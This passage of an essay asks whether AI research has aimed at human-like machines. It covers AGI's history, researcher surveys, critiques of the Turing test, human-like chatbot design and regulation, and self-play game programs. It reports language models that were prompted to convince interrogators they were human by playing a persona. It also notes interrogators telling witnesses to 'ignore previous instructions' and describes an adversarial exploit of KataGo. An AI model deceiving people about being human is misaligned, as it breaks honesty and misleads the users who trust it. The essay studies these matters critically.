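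Brooks explicitly broke with human-like AI. He wanted to build creatures that people would regard as intelligent, and said he had no particular interest in showing how human beings work. But his engineering argument still relied on nature as a guide, with a different animal in place of humans. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, published in the same journal volume, the philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied that an agent can do a lot by reacting to what is in front of it but needs concepts to think about what isn't there.

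The evolutionary inference has held up only in part. A skill that took a long time to evolve isn't necessarily hard to engineer, and language models have learned to write and to prove theorems without first mastering the physical world. But Brooks was right that the skills people find effortless would be some of the hardest to build. His view of the body also still has support. AAAI (2025), a report on the future of research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, has a chapter on embodied AI that traces its central idea to Brooks's paper. In the society's survey, 31 per cent of respondents chose to answer questions on the topic, and 75 per cent of those agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. Because they chose the topic themselves, that figure probably overstates support across the field.

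Brooks himself returned to human-like AI in 1993, when he and his colleagues began work on Cog, a robot with a head, arms and torso. They reasoned that a machine would need a human-like body to develop human-like intelligence.

### Statistics, proofs and a name to avoid

The leading AI textbook from 1995 onwards defined the field as the study of rational agents, and most researchers in the 1990s worked on neither insect-like robots nor humanoids. Much of the new work was statistical. In speech recognition, for example, engineers made progress by using large collections of recordings to estimate how likely each sequence of sounds and words was, and relied much less on linguists' rules about how speech works. Judea Pearl's *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988) gave researchers an efficient way to update many connected probabilities as evidence arrived. Pearl had taken some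 inspiration from human reasoning, but an answer was correct if it followed the mathematics of probability, which people often get wrong.

Formal reasoning moved even further from the human model. According to the chapter on reasoning in the AAAI report, early AI researchers worked on both plausible reasoning, such as arguing by analogy, and reasoning with guarantees, but over the years the focus shifted towards guarantees. The chapter defends this shift on the grounds that reasoning with guarantees is hard for people, so a machine that can do it makes up for a human weakness. Engineers use the resulting programs to check computer chips and communications protocols for errors. One family, SAT solvers, determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. These formulas can contain far more variables than a person could keep track of, so a solver that reasoned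 like a person would be useless.

Many machine-learning researchers also stopped calling their work AI. John Markoff reported in *The New York Times* in 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term for fear of being taken for wild-eyed dreamers. The commercial market for expert systems had collapsed at the end of the 1980s, and "machine learning" or "informatics" was safer on a grant application. The change of name is therefore weak evidence about researchers' aims, since they could drop an embarrassing label and keep the ambition. Their work is better evidence. Pat Langley, a founding editor of the journal *Machine Learning*, recalled in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011) that the early community had been interested in human learning and in complex tasks such as problem solving, and that much of this gave way to classification and prediction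 on shared datasets.

Some researchers kept pursuing the old aims. Newell spent the 1980s on Soar, a single program architecture meant to account for all of human cognition, and set out the project in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to write down the common-sense knowledge that every adult has. Both projects lasted for decades, but by the 1990s someone could have a full career in AI without working on anything like them.

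### Nilsson's employment test and the label AGI

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford researcher whom Lighthill had consulted, wanted the field to return to its original goal. In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), he described how researchers had turned from general problem solvers to "performance programs", highly competent in one small area, and predicted that they would return to general ones. Ten years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he proposed a way to measure human-level AI.

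He started from the view that real human-level AI would have to be able to do most of the things people do for pay. The employment test measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. If machines could do 150 of 1,000 listed jobs to an employer's satisfaction, the score would be 15 per cent. It tests only for human-level AI, since a machine can pass without working like a person or being mistaken for one.

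Nilsson knew that a thousand special-purpose programs, one for each job, would score as well on the employment test as one machine that could learn any of those jobs. He thought building separate programs was the wrong approach. He wanted a single system with a modest set of built-in abilities that people could then teach, much as an employer trains a new worker, which is also close to Turing's plan for a child machine. But the test does not require a single teachable system. The score also depends on how finely someone divides work into jobs and on what counts as acceptable performance.

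Other researchers had begun to use a new name for the same ambition. The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security by Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could do almost any industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. Few AI researchers noticed the paper. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel was looking for a title for a collection of papers on building thinking machines, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested the same phrase without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The collection, which Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, came out in 2007, and annual conferences followed from 2008. Goertzel needed another term because "AI" no longer implied the original goal.

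For some years AGI was a fringe interest. By August 2025 it was on the programme of IJCAI, one of the main academic AI conferences. *How far are we away from Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025) brought together four researchers there, including the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, to debate when AGI might arrive. The organisers listed the definition of AGI among the matters in dispute.

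### What researchers write and what they answer

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Abeba Birhane, Pratyusha Kalluri and colleagues studied more systematically what machine-learning researchers value. They took 100 highly cited papers from the two leading machine-learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They went through each paper line by line, marked every passage justifying the project or praising a feature of it, and identified 59 values.

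Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96 per cent of the papers. The other leading values were generalisation (doing well on new data), quantitative evidence, efficiency, building on past work and novelty. Resemblance to human thought was not among them. Only 15 per cent of the papers linked their project to a need in society, and 1 per cent discussed possible harms.

The study counts against the idea that machine-learning researchers have generally seen themselves as building human-like minds. It is weaker evidence about human-level AI, because someone who hopes to reach it eventually will still justify a particular paper by its accuracy or speed. The newest papers in the sample date from 2019, before today's chatbots, so the study describes the field as it was then.

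The AAAI report includes more recent opinion, from a survey of the society's community that drew 475 responses. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of respondents gave priority to designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23 per cent to the direct pursuit of AGI.

In the AAAI sample, 67 per cent of respondents gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation and 19 per cent gave a corporate research environment, so the companies that spend the most on AGI were lightly represented. About a fifth of respondents were students, and 53 per cent were in North America. Respondents also chose which topics to answer, and just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, so the split on AGI may come from fewer than 475 people.

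The choice is also somewhat artificial, because a researcher could want AGI and want it to be safe, and someone who picked the first option has not rejected AGI as a goal. Other answers suggest that many respondents want several things at once. Of those who took the questions on reasoning, 47 per cent called a focus on human-level reasoning essential and another 41.6 per cent called it valuable. For reasoning in specific domains, the figures were 42.8 and 49.6 per cent. Human-level ability is clearly still a respectable aim, but it has no special priority over building a good tool for a field such as chemistry. The chapter expresses uncertainty about how many researchers realise that successful applications of formal reasoning already depend on "decidedly superhuman" levels of it.

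Another result from the survey attracted more press attention. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 per cent of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That is a forecast about a method and does not show that they had given up on AGI as a goal. The survey also found that 82 per cent wanted the public to control any AGI that private companies develop, and 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

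O'Donovan and colleagues ran a much larger survey in the summer of 2024. They invited nearly 100,000 people who had recently posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. Fifty-one per cent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 per cent disagreed and 25 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, while those who didn't were more likely to name hype as their main worry. The response rate was under 8 per cent, and more than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations. The researchers also left AGI undefined, so respondents who agreed may have had different systems in mind. The result shows what respondents expect, but a person can expect AGI without working towards it or wanting it.

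The most recent assessment of AI by an expert panel, the third AI100 report, hardly mentions the founders' goal in its headline findings. AI100, a Stanford project that grew out of a 2008–09 panel on the long-term future of AI, recruits a new panel every five years to answer the same questions. The 2021 panel treated progress in understanding human intelligence and the prospects for more general AI as separate questions, much as Lighthill would have wanted. The third report, by a panel of 12, appeared on November 10, 2026. Constantin (2026) notes in *Stanford AI100 report* that the panel included Peter Norvig and that the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired it.

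Smith (2026) lists the panel's 12 main conclusions in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. They cover subjects such as investment, science, cybersecurity, war, faked images and the public's lack of influence, and none is about whether machines are becoming more like people. People appear mainly as users, victims or the public whose lives AI is changing. The panel does say that AI is transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which many had thought were beyond it. It credits the main advances in generative AI over the past five years to scaling, or training systems with ever more computing power and data. Wooldridge described the outcome as "powerful general purpose AI tools", which is close to what Nilsson had asked for, although "tools" doesn't suggest a colleague.

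## Is passing for human a sensible goal?

By the 1990s most AI researchers were working on something narrower than a human-like machine, but the Turing test was still the best-known statement of the field's goal. A 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg defined AI as building a symbol system that could reliably pass it. This is the most literal form of the goal claim, and it is a poor research goal. Language models have now passed the test, largely by playing a character. Whether a product should seem human is a separate question that depends more on the product's purpose.

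### Hayes and Ford's case against the test

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford urged AI researchers to abandon the test. They read Turing as proposing a real experiment and a definite research goal, and thought the test failed as both.

A machine passes the Turing test when the judge finds no difference between it and a human. Psychology students learn early not to design experiments like this, which succeed by detecting nothing. The result might mean that the machine is intelligent, or that the judge never asked the question that would have exposed it. To decide which, someone has to say which questions would expose a machine, and Turing designed the game to avoid arguing about that.

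The result therefore depends on the judge. Hayes and Ford give the example of the original game, in which a man pretends to be a woman. The linguist Robin Lakoff had found that American women use a wider range of colour words than men, who tend to say "red" for both crimson and scarlet. A well-read judge would look for this, so a good impostor would have to know about it too, and any new research on how men and women talk could change the outcome. Judges' ideas of what is human also shift. In the Loebner competition, an annual contest for chatbots that began in 1991, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed, informative paragraphs.

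Hayes and Ford also complained that the test does not measure partial progress. A man who slipped up in a tenth of what he said would almost always lose, and so would a machine that was nine-tenths convincing. A research group could work for years without a score to show whether it was getting closer.

Their most damaging objection is that, to win, a machine must hide any ability that people lack. It must also make the real person look less human, since the judge will name one player as the machine. One Loebner winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that anyone who sets out to pass the test is building "an artificial con artist". The problem follows from the rules of the game, so better judges or longer conversations wouldn't fix it.

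They were less persuasive when they argued that half of humanity would fail the test because, if two people played, the judge would have to call one of them a machine. Two equally convincing people would each be called the machine half the time, which counts as passing.

Finally, Hayes and Ford thought the test made AI researchers disown their successes. People called expert systems "brittle" because each worked only in its intended domain, although nobody complains that a lawnmower can only mow lawns. Engineers were putting AI techniques into cameras, photocopiers and cars, and often not calling the results AI. These products were useful because they were unlike people. They pointed out that human cognition is not in short supply, and that a truly human-like program "would be nearly useless". They preferred machines that extend what people can do, and said they would happily own several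 "idiot savants" for jobs such as mowing the lawn and preparing tax returns.

### What aviators learned from birds

Hayes and Ford developed the comparison with flight that Wang later used. For centuries, would-be aviators tried to build artificial birds, with feathers, flapping wings and sometimes a beak. That was reasonable while nobody knew how birds flew, since the beak might have mattered. According to Hayes and Ford, progress came when inventors stopped imitating birds and divided the problem into functions such as lift, power-to-weight ratio and control. The Wright brothers solved these one at a time using box kites, launch catapults and vertical fins, none of which birds have.

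Hayes and Ford's statement that the airfoil "was not discovered in nature" is too strong. Otto Lilienthal, the German engineer whose glides in the 1890s inspired the Wrights, called his main book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation* (1889). He studied storks, measured the forces on flat and curved surfaces, and showed how much better a wing lifts when it is slightly arched, as a bird's is. The Wrights started from his figures and later corrected them with their own wind tunnel. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote that buzzards seem to recover their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers controlled their gliders by twisting the wings. Orville Wright's later account of what they owed to birds seems fairer than Hayes and Ford's. He said that learning to fly from birds was like learning magic from a magician, because you notice how the trick works only once you know what to look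 for.

So the pioneers did learn from birds, but they looked for principles they could use and dropped the rest. Hayes and Ford could accept most of this, since they note that aeronautical engineers still look to birds for inspiration. They also doubted that an aeroplane would ever land on a tree branch. In 2021, engineers at Stanford got a small four-rotor drone to land on one, using legs modelled on a falcon's. They copied the bird because they wanted a machine to do something birds are good at, which is a better reason than wanting it to look like a bird.

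A more serious weakness of the analogy is that thinking, unlike flying, has no single standard of success. A flying machine succeeds if it stays up under control, and anyone can measure how far it goes and how much it carries without comparing it to a bird. Chess has rules for who wins, but whether a reply is tactful depends on how people respond. Hayes and Ford would answer that engineers only need a standard for each function, as aviators had for lift and stability. That works for tax software, but less well for a machine meant to hold a conversation. The analogy shows that a machine can be useful without imitating people, but not how to tell whether it is intelligent.

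### Was it ever meant as an experiment?

Gonçalves (2025) replies to Hayes and Ford in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*. He finds their criticism of practical imitation tests compelling, but thinks they misread Turing, whose test he sees as a thought experiment.

On this reading, Turing gave the game its odd features to accommodate particular opponents. He had been content with chess as a first test of machine intelligence. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi objected to the idea of thinking machines. Turing's critics dismissed chess because it follows fixed rules, and demanded that a machine master language. Jefferson had also imagined placing a mechanical tortoise beside a real one, expecting the real one to expose the fake, and had argued that male and female behaviour depends on sex hormones. A game in which a man or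 a machine imitates a woman by text alone answers him on his own terms. Hayes and Ford complained that Turing had chosen a parochial human skill as the mark of intelligence, but according to Gonçalves, his critics chose it.

Gonçalves also denies that Turing encouraged trickery. Turing expected human-like mistakes to appear as a by-product of learning, and in a 1951 broadcast he said that arranging a machine's education to produce an intended result would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves blames the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum for the shift towards trickery. In 1966 Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that turned a user's remarks into a therapist's questions, as a striking form of Turing's test. The Loebner competition then attracted programs in the same style. This disgusted Minsky, who in 1995 urged the competition's founder to revoke "his stupid prize".

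This argument is convincing about the contest and where the demand for conversation came from, but it fits Turing's text less well. In the 1950 paper, he suggested that a machine playing the game would deliberately make arithmetical mistakes to confuse the interrogator. He also wrote that the only satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves quotes that line and takes it as a call to build a learning machine. Even if he is right about Turing, Hayes and Ford's objections still apply to anyone who adopts the test as a target now.

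### Language models pass

Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time on a split screen, and after up to five minutes had to say which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited online. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. After exclusions, Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games.

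They tested three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, alongside a version of ELIZA. The researchers told all three models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them some background about the game and recent news. In some games, the researchers also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, a persona they had picked after trying five prompts on seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human.

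| Machine | Undergraduates | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

Across both groups, GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with the persona and LLaMa won 56 per cent. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent and LLaMa 38 per cent. Jones and Bergen then repeated the test with 205 new online participants and 15-minute conversations. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used GPT-5, which won 59 per cent of its games with the same persona. LLaMa again won 56 per cent, and ELIZA won 17 per cent.

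These results answer two of Hayes and Ford's complaints. Interrogators usually spotted ELIZA, so the experiment could detect an obvious difference, and GPT-4.5 did significantly better than 50 per cent, which is a positive result rather than a failure to find a difference. The win rates also give a graded score. But a reader who took them as a measure of progress in AI would conclude that there had been almost none in half a century, because GPT-4o, with only the basic instructions, did no better than ELIZA, a script from the 1960s.

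The complaint about judges still applies. The undergraduates did better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus life. They also asked more questions about logic and mathematics. Interrogators were most often right when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, though few tried either. Knowing about language models or using chatbots often made no consistent difference. Jones and Bergen did not recruit experts, pay people for correct answers or let them practise with feedback. Any of these changes, or a conversation lasting hours, might lower the machines' scores.

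GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than the human witnesses were. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and GPT-4.5 fitted that idea better than many real people did. Some interrogators even judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be AI. GPT-4.5 had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old, and the human witnesses might have been judged human more often if they had been given the same instructions.

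### What did passing settle?

The UC San Diego Turing test showed that a machine can pass for a stranger in a short text conversation without the other person noticing. That matters for fraud and trust online, whatever it implies about intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and says they seem to be very good at it. Hayes and Ford had made the same complaint three decades earlier.

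The result is much weaker evidence of intelligence. Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic, but only 12 per cent of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts were mostly about style and conversational flow. Those who judged a witness human because it didn't know something tended to be right, since ignorance had become a sign of being human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test is now best understood as measuring human-likeness. In 1950, a lack of intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to a machine seeming human. A language model instead has to hide how much it knows, and this problem will get worse as models improve.

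It is also unclear whether the models passed on Gonçalves's terms. He accepts that machines now pass, but he holds that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically for the test. The models learned their language from human writing, much as he would want, but then needed instructions to play a character chosen because it worked. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model. Both points are true, but the persona is still a disguise. Without it, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa still beat the 30 per cent in Turing's forecast when the two groups of participants are combined, though not among the undergraduates.

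Gonçalves credits passing for human with the scientific discoveries that performance improves markedly once models have enough data and computing power, and that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. These findings are important, but they came from training models to predict text, and researchers would have made them even if nobody had ever played the imitation game. The test confirmed an ability that developers had achieved while working on something else, which counts against the idea that AI needs passing for human as a goal.

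### Products that seem human

Many chatbots and robots now seem human by design. In *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, Axelsson and Shevlin (2026) distinguish two concepts that people often confuse. Anthropomorphism is a user's tendency to see human qualities in a machine, while anthropomimesis, a term from a 2025 paper by Shevlin, is a developer's decision to build human-like features into it. Shevlin calls a system weakly anthropomimetic if it resembles humans only superficially, as ELIZA did, and robustly anthropomimetic if it comes much closer to human patterns of thought and behaviour, as he thinks ChatGPT does. The distinction helps in assigning responsibility. A vacuum cleaner's maker bears little responsibility if someone falls in love with it, but a company that gives a chatbot a name, a flirtatious manner and a memory of past conversations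 has encouraged that response.

Ying and colleagues make the main practical argument for human-like design, which is that people can anticipate a partner who reasons as they do and so spend less effort puzzling over unexpected behaviour. This is a good argument for machines that do reason in a human way, but not for machines that only seem to, because their users will predict the wrong things. Claude's explanation of its own addition is a small example. It describes the method taught in school, which sounds human but isn't what the model did.

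In *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), the proceedings of a workshop on machines that infer what others think and feel, the editors argue that engineers shouldn't treat every human bias as a flaw, because biases help people trust one another and guess more quickly what someone else will do. Yet they end by suggesting that human-like social intelligence perhaps should not be AI's ultimate engineering goal, partly because giving up that goal might make people less inclined to treat machines as human.

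Misplaced trust is the most ordinary danger. Rodney Brooks, whose own robots once included the humanoid Cog, has long argued that people expect a robot to be able to do what its appearance suggests. In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), he applies a similar idea to both technologies. He thinks people are "lured in by human language" with generative AI and by human appearance with humanoid robots. A person who can chat about medicine usually knows some medicine, and a person with hands can usually open a jar, but neither inference is safe with a machine. Brooks has a commercial interest here, since he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots. Makers of humanoids can also answer that stairs, doors and tools already fit the human body, which is a reason to give a robot legs and hands but isn't a reason to give it a face.

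Attachment is a danger even when the user knows what the machine is. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. She later campaigned for regulation of companion chatbots in California. The case shows why a warning label may not be enough, although a lawsuit can't establish how common such harm is.

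Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's consumer AI business, raised a different worry in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that developers could soon build what he called seemingly conscious AI by combining fluent language, a long memory, a consistent personality and claims to have feelings. He saw no evidence that existing systems are conscious, but he feared that many people would come to believe they are and would campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He wanted companies to avoid designs that suggest an inner life and to build in reminders that the system is a machine. The proposal makes sense if the appearance is false. But if a machine did become conscious, training it never to say so would remove one of the few clues that it was.

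### An AI editor with its own cursor

Most of these arguments concern companionship or belief. Yin, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *It Felt a Bit Eerie*, looked at an everyday task instead, and asked what happens when an AI writing assistant behaves like a human co-author. They built three versions of a text editor, all using GPT-4o to suggest rewordings and add comments:

- The most machine-like version made suggestions only when the writer pressed a button.
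- The middle version made suggestions while the writer was still typing, and they appeared instantly.
- The most human-like version also worked during the writing, but it had a visible cursor that wandered through the text as if reading, then highlighted words and typed each suggestion letter by letter.

The researchers based the timing and cursor movements partly on watching eight colleagues edit an essay. They then asked 48 people to write a short opinion piece about smartphones, 16 with each version. Afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires about the assistant, tried the other two versions on shorter tasks and gave interviews.

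People found live suggestions more human and sometimes more efficient, because they could edit as they went. But the assistant often proposed things the writer was about to say anyway, since it had access to the text but not the writer's plan. Some writers lost their train of thought, and some worried that the suggestions were steering their argument. The assistant's cursor showed people which passage it was working on, so they could carry on elsewhere, but it also made several feel watched or hurried. One thought the cursor was chasing theirs and that they should type faster.

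On a questionnaire about the assistant as a partner, the button version averaged 76.3, the live version 64.7 and the version with the cursor 77.4. Yin and colleagues suggest that live suggestions raised expectations of human-like communication, which the cursor helped to meet. They advise designers to make an assistant either fully human-like or fully machine-like, or to let users switch. The figures also support the simpler conclusion that imitating a human editor brought the score back to roughly where it had been with a button. With 16 people per version and many comparisons, the differences are only suggestive, and the researchers compared people's impressions, not the quality of their essays. In the interviews, participants generally wanted a tool and didn't think it needed to seem human.

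The cursor's wandering was also a pretence, an animation added by software that sent the model the whole text at once. It still helped some writers, which complicates the case against false appearances. A fake signal can be useful if people can learn something true from it, such as where the next suggestion will appear.

### Rules in California and China

Lawmakers have concentrated on chatbots that form relationships. The California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), which the governor approved on October 13, covers "companion chatbots". Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting Requirements* (2025) describes these as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by having anthropomorphic features and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes chatbots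 used only for customer service or business operations, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and some stand-alone consumer devices.

If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, its operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it is not. In effect, the law requires disclosure when a chatbot could pass an informal Turing test. Operators must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* adds that they must publish this procedure, report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors. Further safeguards apply to users the operator knows are minors. According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims,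 most of the duties took effect on January 1, 2026, and annual reporting begins on July 1, 2027.

Telling people that they are dealing with AI is a good remedy for deception but a weak one for attachment. Some writers in Yin and colleagues' study felt judged by the AI even though they knew what it was.

China's rules go further towards regulating the relationship itself. Five government agencies issued them on April 10, 2026, and they took effect on July 15. According to the Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), they apply to services that simulate human personality traits, thinking patterns and communication styles in continuous emotional interaction with users. These services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or set off extreme emotional reactions. The law firm Latham & Watkins also describes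 safety assessments, duties to prevent addiction, and protections for elderly users.

Neither government has banned human-like chatbots. A commentary in Just Security contrasts China's approach with American state laws, which centre on protecting children and preventing suicide. It argues that the United States should treat emotional dependency as a risk for people of every age. Rules about dependency would be harder to enforce than a required notice, because an inspector can check whether a chatbot discloses that it is a machine but would struggle to say when an adult's fondness for one has become dependency.

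## Do machines need human-like methods to match people?

A machine has to imitate people to pass the Turing test because the judge is looking for a person. The method claim offers a more serious reason to copy people. It holds that only human-like methods will produce a machine as capable as they are. Deep Blue's win refuted this for chess but not for general ability. People are the only known example of general intelligence, so they are the only working design an engineer can study. They also learn new things from very little experience. If human methods explain this, a machine without them might continue to do worse than people at tasks where there is little experience to learn from.

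### Two hours of Frostbite

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), Lake, Ullman and colleagues illustrated this argument with Frostbite, a 1983 Atari game. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding bears and other hazards, and must get inside before time runs out.

A year earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had published DQN, a neural network that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen pixels and the score. For any situation *s* and joystick move *a*, it estimated *Q*(*s*, *a*), the expected total score from making that move and then playing as well as possible. It reached human level or better on 29 of the games, but did badly at Frostbite, which requires planning far ahead.

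DeepMind compared DQN with a professional gamer who had practised each game for about two hours. DQN played Frostbite for about 924 hours and replayed each frame about eight more times during training, but its score was still less than 10 per cent of the gamer's. Improved versions reached 83 and 96 per cent, but the one that reached 83 was below 3.5 per cent after two hours of play, not much better than pressing buttons at random. Two researchers, Ullman and Tenenbaum, tried the game themselves. After watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube, each matched the professional's score within about 20 minutes of practice.

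People can also do more with what they have learned. Someone who knows Frostbite can try for the lowest possible score, or beat a friend by only a few points to spare the friend's feelings. DQN would need retraining for each new goal, and even a change in the objects' colour would ruin its play.

Lake and colleagues attributed the difference to several ingredients of human thought. Infants expect objects to be solid and to persist, and expect other agents to have goals. People build models of what causes what, assemble new concepts from old parts, and get better at learning. A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because a human player brings years of experience to the game and DQN starts with none. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that their point was that people never start from scratch.

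That reply leaves open where a machine should get its prior knowledge. Lake and colleagues allowed that future networks might learn some of the ingredients instead of having them built in. They also called AI research that ignores human cognition "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach". They argue that a machine needs these ingredients to learn as people do, and that studying people is a good source of engineering ideas. This is weaker than the method claim, which people often cite the paper to support.

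Later systems closed most of the gap. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set, including Frostbite, but it needed tens of billions of frames. Other researchers limited their programs to about two hours of play per game. EfficientZero, published by Weirui Ye and colleagues in 2021, achieved a median of 109 per cent of the human score across 26 games. It learned a model of each game and used it to plan ahead, much as Lake and colleagues had recommended. But in 2023 a program called BBF did about as well without planning, mainly by using a larger network and training it more on each frame. Both programs still fell short of the human score on Frostbite.

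The newest language models can apply knowledge from elsewhere to an unfamiliar game, which is closer to what people do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test, because it puts the player into small games without instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 per cent for the company's new model. The software company MindStudio notes that OpenAI used an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning between steps, and compared the result with older models tested under less favourable conditions. It also says that the team behind the benchmark sees a real step change in interactive reasoning, but no proof of general intelligence. Even so, machines' difficulty in learning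 new games is no longer good evidence for the method claim.

### Search, self-play and the Bitter Lesson

The evidence against the claim begins with Deep Blue, which examined more than 100 million chess positions a second, while a strong human player considers a few at most. Its method was very unlike a person's, but much of its knowledge came from people. IBM's engineers programmed it to score positions using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king, and grandmasters helped them prepare its openings.

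In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general rule from cases like this. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a more general method overtakes the program by using far more computation. Sutton thought this had happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper. He still wanted machines that can "discover like we can", but thought that building in people's existing discoveries made this harder.

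AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, is the clearest example. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, learned partly from records of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go and no human games. It learned by self-play, using the results of games against itself as training data.

The program's neural network looks at a position and produces two things. One is a probability *p*(*a*) for each possible move *a*, and the other is a forecast *v* of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program explores about 1,600 continuations, concentrating on moves that the network favours or that it has not yet examined much. This search gives an improved set of probabilities, π(*a*), which the program uses to choose its move. When the game ends with result *z*, which is 1 for a win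 and −1 for a loss, training adjusts the network to reduce

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty that discourages very large connection strengths. The first part improves the forecast. The second makes the network's first impression of a position more like its conclusion after searching. A better network then makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

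Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but it played worse, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. Monroe and colleagues later found the same split between strength and human-likeness in chess. AlphaGo Zero also learned in an unusual order. It understood "ladders", long chases that can run across the whole board, only late in its training, although human beginners soon learn to read them.

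Its play still partly resembled that of human professionals. It rediscovered many of the corner sequences they had worked out over centuries, and later preferred some they had not played. This fits McCarthy's view that methods depend more on the problem than on the solver.

Go is also an unusually favourable case because it has exact rules, a computer can simulate it quickly, and every game has a clear winner. Few jobs have all these features. Rodney Brooks raised another objection in "A Better Lesson", his reply to Sutton, arguing that human ingenuity had moved elsewhere rather than disappeared. For example, engineers designed the networks that succeeded at image recognition to treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears in a picture, because they already knew that moving an object doesn't change what it is.

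Programs like AlphaGo Zero also have weaknesses that people don't. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a strong Go program that learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games, mostly by tricking KataGo into losing a large ring of stones. A competent amateur would have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and won 14 games out of 15 against the program. Self-play had made KataGo superhuman without giving it the ordinary competence that people assume such a strong player must have.

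### Darwiche on tasks that needed less than expected

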